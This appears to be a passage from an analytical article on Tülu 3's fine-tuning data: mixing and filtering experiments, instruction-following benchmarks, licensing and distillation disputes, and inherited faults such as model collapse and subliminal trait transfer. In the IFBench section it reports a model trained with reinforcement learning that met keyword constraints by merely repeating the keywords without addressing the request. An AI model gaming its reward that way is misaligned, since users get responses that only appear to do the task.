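| RDS+, with samples from Arena Hard | 67.3 | 78.7 |

Random selection beat the mixture that Ai2 had spent months tuning by hand, but the seven tasks did not include IFEval, MATH or any safety test, all of which Ai2 had been balancing. OpenMathInstruct 2 makes up 54% of the pool, which probably explains the high GSM8K score of the plain random selection. The same selection would contain only about 5,900 of the persona instruction-following examples, instead of 29,980, so its IFEval score would probably have been lower. The random selections also drew on datasets that Ai2 had already picked, so the result casts doubt on the proportions more than on the choice of sources.

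RDS+ had an advantage because it was given sample questions from the tasks it was tested on. When the researchers took the samples from Arena Hard instead, a set of difficult chatbot requests, the average fell to 67.3, well below the score for Ai2's mixture. The method works well for a developer who knows which tasks matter, but using that knowledge reintroduces the risk of fitting the data to the benchmarks. Processing the pool took 87 GPU-hours, a little under half as many as Ai2 used to finetune its 8-billion-parameter model.

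Djuhera and colleagues tried filtering by quality instead. They had Llama 3.3 70B label every example in the Tülu 3 mixture and in SmolTalk, a mixture of about a million examples built for small chat models. The two mixtures were complementary, since 95% of Tülu 3's examples have a single exchange, while 70% of SmolTalk's have several.

In a trial on samples of about 100,000 examples from each source, the researchers kept only the highest-rated ones. Llama 3.1 8B trained on these scored 64.4 on IFEval, compared with 66.0 for the unfiltered Tülu 3 sample, and lost almost two points on HumanEval. The filter had left fewer examples of some kinds of task, so the researchers added back 3,000 slightly lower-rated examples from those categories. The HumanEval score recovered, but the IFEval score fell a little further, to 63.9.

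Applying the revised filter to the full datasets produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. Training on it gave an average score of 51.6 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 50.3 for Tülu 3 and 51.4 for SmolTalk. The lead over SmolTalk is small enough to be due to chance. The lead over Tülu 3 is more convincing, particularly because TuluTalk has 14% fewer examples, but Tülu 3 still scored higher on code, and none of the benchmarks tested safety.

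Ai2 later moved to smaller mixing experiments. For the instruct version of a later model family, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes tests built around a base of 100,000 examples, about a tenth of the Tülu 3 mixture. Other researchers still use the Tülu 3 data to test automatic mixing methods. *CausalMix* (2026) does so but leaves out the multilingual part. Ai2's own benchmarks included no multilingual test, so its ablations could not have shown how much the 100,000 multilingual prompts helped.

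### More kinds of constraint

Ai2 followed up on the IFEval problem with IFBench, a benchmark with 58 constraints that do not occur in IFEval. One requires two statements for every question in the response. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 72.8 on IFEval after SFT but only 20.7 on IFBench. The finished model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Other developers' models had the same weakness. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models of the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

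The researchers wrote 29 further constraint types for training, separate from those in IFBench. They attached these and IFEval's 25 types to prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT mixture, often several to a prompt, and trained with reinforcement learning, using a program to check the responses. This raised the preference-tuned model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. In a separate experiment, they kept the 29 new types and varied how many of IFEval's types they added, which had little effect on IFBench scores, though a larger and more varied set of constraints helped overall.

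This suggests that the persona data covered too few kinds of constraint, however many personas were used. A nurse and a truck driver give a model different things to write about, but a ban on commas is the same test for both. However, Pyatkin and colleagues changed the training method as well as the constraints. They found that reinforcement learning did better than preference tuning on identical prompts, but they did not try SFT on the wider set of constraints. Persona examples covering 54 types of constraint might therefore have generalized to new types much better than examples covering 25.

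The gain came with a drop in the model's AlpacaEval 2 score, from 33.5 to 21.3, and some responses satisfied the constraints without addressing the request. Given a word problem about a flower shop and a list of required keywords, one model just repeated the keywords in bold. Adding a second reward for general quality brought AlpacaEval 2 back to 31.6, but the IFBench score then reached only 30.

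## The dispute over training on other models' outputs

Models wrote about three-quarters of the responses in the Tülu 3 SFT mixture. This estimate counts all the math, coding, safety and instruction-following data and the 100,000 WildChat conversations, which make up 717,490 of the 939,344 examples. People typed the prompts in WildChat, but GPT-4 wrote the answers, and SFT trains a model only on the answers. Most of the other 221,854 examples come from datasets that people wrote, such as No Robots and Aya, or from older research collections, such as FLAN v2. The count probably understates the models' influence because longer responses carry more weight in training.

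Most of the model-written responses came from OpenAI. The clearest exception is the 50,000 OpenMathInstruct 2 solutions, which came from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have written the persona Python answers.

### Provider terms and dataset licenses

OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). It is debatable whether a nonprofit's research model competes with ChatGPT. Ai2 compared Tülu 3 with GPT-4o and offered a public demo, but its model card, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B SFT*, describes the models as intended for research and education. Terms of use are also a contract, so they most clearly bind the customer who generated the data. It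 is less clear whether they apply to someone who downloads the data but never had an account.

Ai2 released the mixture under ODC-BY, a license that allows reuse with attribution. On the dataset's page, Ai2 warns that parts of the mixture have different licenses and that some of these, such as the license for No Robots, prohibit commercial use. Ai2 can grant only the rights it holds, so this license does not remove any restrictions OpenAI placed on the responses in the mixture.

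The Tülu 3 models are covered by Meta's Llama 3.1 license, which lets developers train other models on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. This condition is much easier to comply with than a ban on competing.

Earlier Tülu mixtures included ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted through a sharing site. Ai2 left it out of Tülu 3, apparently because those users had not clearly agreed to the use of their conversations as training data. WildChat's users, by contrast, had agreed to the collection of their conversations in return for free access to the chatbot. Ai2 could reject ShareGPT and still use GPT-4o because its concern was the users' consent, not OpenAI's. The two datasets raise much the same question under OpenAI's terms.

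### The 2026 dispute over Chinese developers

By 2026 distillation had become a dispute between governments. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research" but object to its scale and the means of access. According to the advisory, the companies used a gray market of proxies to get around regional restrictions, spread their requests across providers to avoid detection, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them.

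Ai2, by contrast, named its teacher models and published their outputs. Its persona pipelines needed roughly 570,000 successful requests, one for each prompt and one for each response, while the agencies allege millions of exchanges. But the training technique is the same, and the agencies say DeepSeek used American models to improve its SFT, among other things.

Some details of the advisory are hard to accept as written. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released for others to use and adapt. These problems do not refute the general charge, but they make it harder to judge how much distillation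 contributed to any particular model.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and concluded that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Some of its examples closely resemble Tülu 3. In November 2024, the same month Ai2 released Tülu 3, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model.

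At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official familiar with the exchange. The official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

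Ge and colleagues at Tencent had anticipated part of this dispute in the Persona Hub paper. They warned that someone who queried a strong model with enough personas could extract much of its knowledge, which would threaten the lead of the companies with the best models.

The advisory also recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less. This could hurt open research too, because a provider may struggle to tell a research institute's 150,000 requests for math solutions from a competitor's. Ai2 does not describe checking its persona solutions for correctness, so it might not have noticed if some had been degraded on purpose.

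### Whether imitation transfers ability

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much a developer gains from training on another model's outputs. They finetuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text that included ShareGPT conversations and other ChatGPT answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the finetuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of knowledge and coding, the models did no better than before finetuning, and sometimes worse.

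The researchers concluded that the workers had been swayed by style. On requests that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. After training on the full dataset, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% rate for a second ChatGPT answer to the same request. In one example, the trained model explained a reinforcement learning method in the same confident, orderly way as ChatGPT but got the content completely wrong.

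Imitating a narrow skill worked much better than imitating ChatGPT broadly. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20, and training on the broad ChatGPT data lowered this to 15. Training instead on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised the score to 27, not far below ChatGPT's 31. Tülu 3's persona sets resemble this narrow data because each targets a skill. The instruction-following set had a similarly narrow effect, producing a large gain on IFEval but none on constraints outside it.

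Gudibande and colleagues argued that finetuning mostly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining, so a better base model improves results more than additional imitation data. Tülu 3's results support this point, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored about 12 points higher on average than the 8-billion-parameter one after training on the same SFT mixture.

The scores of the largest Tülu 3 model might seem to contradict their pessimism about imitation. Ai2 reported an average of 80.7 for the finished 405-billion-parameter model, compared with 81.6 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the scores are still useful evidence about the method.

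| Benchmark | Tülu 3 405B after SFT | Tülu 3 405B, final | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | GPT-4o (November 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 10 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 79.0 | 81.6 |
| PopQA | 55.7 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 53.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 88.0 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 83.3 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 67.3 | 66.6 | 68.8 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 86.0 | 88.4 | 84.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 38.5 | 65.0 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 90.9 |

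Tülu 3 beat GPT-4o on five of the ten benchmarks, including factual recall and reasoning. It was furthest behind on AlpacaEval 2, the test of open-ended requests. If training on GPT-4o's outputs had copied its style but not its ability, Tülu 3 should have done relatively better on AlpacaEval 2 and worse on factual recall and reasoning.

Even so, these results do not show that training on GPT-4o's outputs transferred its abilities to Tülu 3. Llama 3.1 405B is about 30 times the size of the largest model that Gudibande and colleagues trained, and Meta's Instruct version of it averaged 79.0. Tülu 3 averaged only 77.5 after SFT alone, and preference tuning and reinforcement learning added the last 3.2 points. Gudibande and colleagues had expected imitation to work well as a substitute for expensive human-written examples when a developer has a strong enough base model, which is roughly the case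 for Tülu 3 405B.

### Inherited faults

A student model can also pick up its teacher's weaknesses and biases, but some of what it picks up is useful. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT output, because the models learned to decline the same kinds of request as ChatGPT. Developers can filter out the faults they know to look for. *Olmo 3* describes removing responses that mention other model developers, as well as those with too many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values in their reasoning. Faults that build up gradually or that a reader cannot see in the data are harder to filter out.

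In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) finetuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, finetuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare content tended to disappear first, and later generations wrote increasingly distorted text. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that collapse did not occur if each generation's synthetic data was added to the real data instead of replacing it.

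Tülu 3's training was very different from the conditions that produced collapse. It included only one round of training on other models' outputs, people wrote part of the data, and the base model had already been trained on a vast amount of other text. The loss of rare content is a more relevant concern because the persona prompts were already more repetitive than human-written ones. Ai2 also reused the persona math data in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, so any gaps in it carry over to those models, though Ai2 mixed it with much other data in both cases.

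Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can inherit a teacher's traits from data in which a content filter would find nothing suspicious. They gave a teacher model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then removed any response that contained anything else. A student finetuned on these numbers named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Teachers with harmful tendencies passed those on in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

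The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved a limited result. If the two models start from the same weights, one small training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, cannot move the student away from the teacher. The hidden signal therefore seems to depend on the models' shared starting point rather than the meaning of the text.

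This condition is reassuring for most of Tülu 3, since a Llama model is unlikely to pick up hidden traits from GPT-4o or Claude. The exception is OpenMathInstruct 2, about 5% of the mixture. Llama 3.1 405B wrote its solutions and has the same base model as Tülu 3 405B, so hidden traits could in principle have passed between them. There is no particular reason to think Meta's model had a harmful trait to pass on. But choosing an open teacher from the same family increases this risk, even though it would ease the concern about permission.

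### Reproducing a recipe with a closed teacher

Hannaneh Hajishirzi, the last author of the Tülu 3 paper, said "We don't leverage any closed datasets" in press coverage quoted in the forum post *Ai2 releases Tülu 3, a fully open-source model*. This is accurate only in the sense that anyone can download the data, most of which was generated by closed models.

Anyone can rerun Tülu 3's finetuning, but changing the data is harder. To find out whether personas made the prompts more varied, for example, a researcher would want to send the same requests without personas to the version of GPT-4o that Ai2 used. A provider can withdraw a model at any time. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, so if that model wrote the Python answers, outside researchers can no longer generate more of them in the same way. Gudibande and colleagues similarly noted in 2023 that some scientific questions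 are hard to answer when the training pipeline includes a black box.

Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight teacher and run it again. Ai2 had some evidence that using one need not lower performance much. When Lambert and colleagues compared judges for their preference data, the model trained on GPT-4o's judgments averaged 57.3 and the one trained on Llama 3.1 405B's averaged 57.2, a difference too small to matter. However, judging responses is a different task from writing them, and the experiment did not test whether Llama could have replaced GPT-4o in the persona pipelines.

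### Teachers and licenses in later open projects

Ai2 partly switched to open-weight teacher models in Olmo 3. Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote most of the new responses in the SFT data for the Think models, which reason at length before answering. Ai2 also built a new persona-driven dataset for instruction following, using personas from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection instead of Tencent's. QwQ-32B wrote the responses, and Ai2 kept only those that passed a program's check that they met the constraints. This left 223,123 examples for the 7-billion-parameter model, more than seven times as many as in Tülu 3's equivalent dataset.

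In a trial, adding up to 100,000 of these examples to a base set of 100,000 raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4, so an open teacher model can produce effective data of this kind. The HumanEval score fell from 35.4 to 25.0 in the same trial.

The Instruct models, which answer directly, still depend heavily on OpenAI's models. Ai2 replaced responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones from GPT-4.1, and used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to generate examples of tool use. It also kept nearly all of Tülu 3's persona math and Python data, which makes up 12% of the 2.15 million prompts. Ai2 may have chosen open teachers for the Think models for practical reasons, since OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of its reasoning models.

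For Olmo 3, Ai2 filtered out examples with noncommercial or unclear licenses, which it had not done for Tülu 3, but it evidently did not treat OpenAI's terms as a reason to exclude data. Using openly licensed teacher models does not fully settle the question of permission either. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that allows distillation, but the American agencies allege that DeepSeek trained R1 on outputs from American models. If they are right, Olmo 3 Think may have learned indirectly from some of those models.

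ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre set a stricter policy for their open Apertus models. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the team filtered noncompliant data, such as data under non-permissive licenses, out of all its post-training datasets. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) kept the rule against restrictively licensed material and published the SFT mixture with the models. But filtering by dataset license does not necessarily remove text that a closed model wrote, because someone can publish GPT-4o's answers under a permissive license, as Ai2 did with much of the Tülu 3 mixture.

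The first Apertus was a much weaker assistant than Ai2's models. In Ai2's tests for *Olmo 3*, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 36.2 on MATH and 70.4 on IFEval, while the smaller OLMo 2 32B scored 49.2 and 85.8. The two models differ in pretraining as well as in post-training data, so the license filter may have had little to do with the gap. Xu and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 follows instructions better than every model they compared it with, including models whose developers release only the weights. A strict license policy therefore does not seem to rule out good instruction following.
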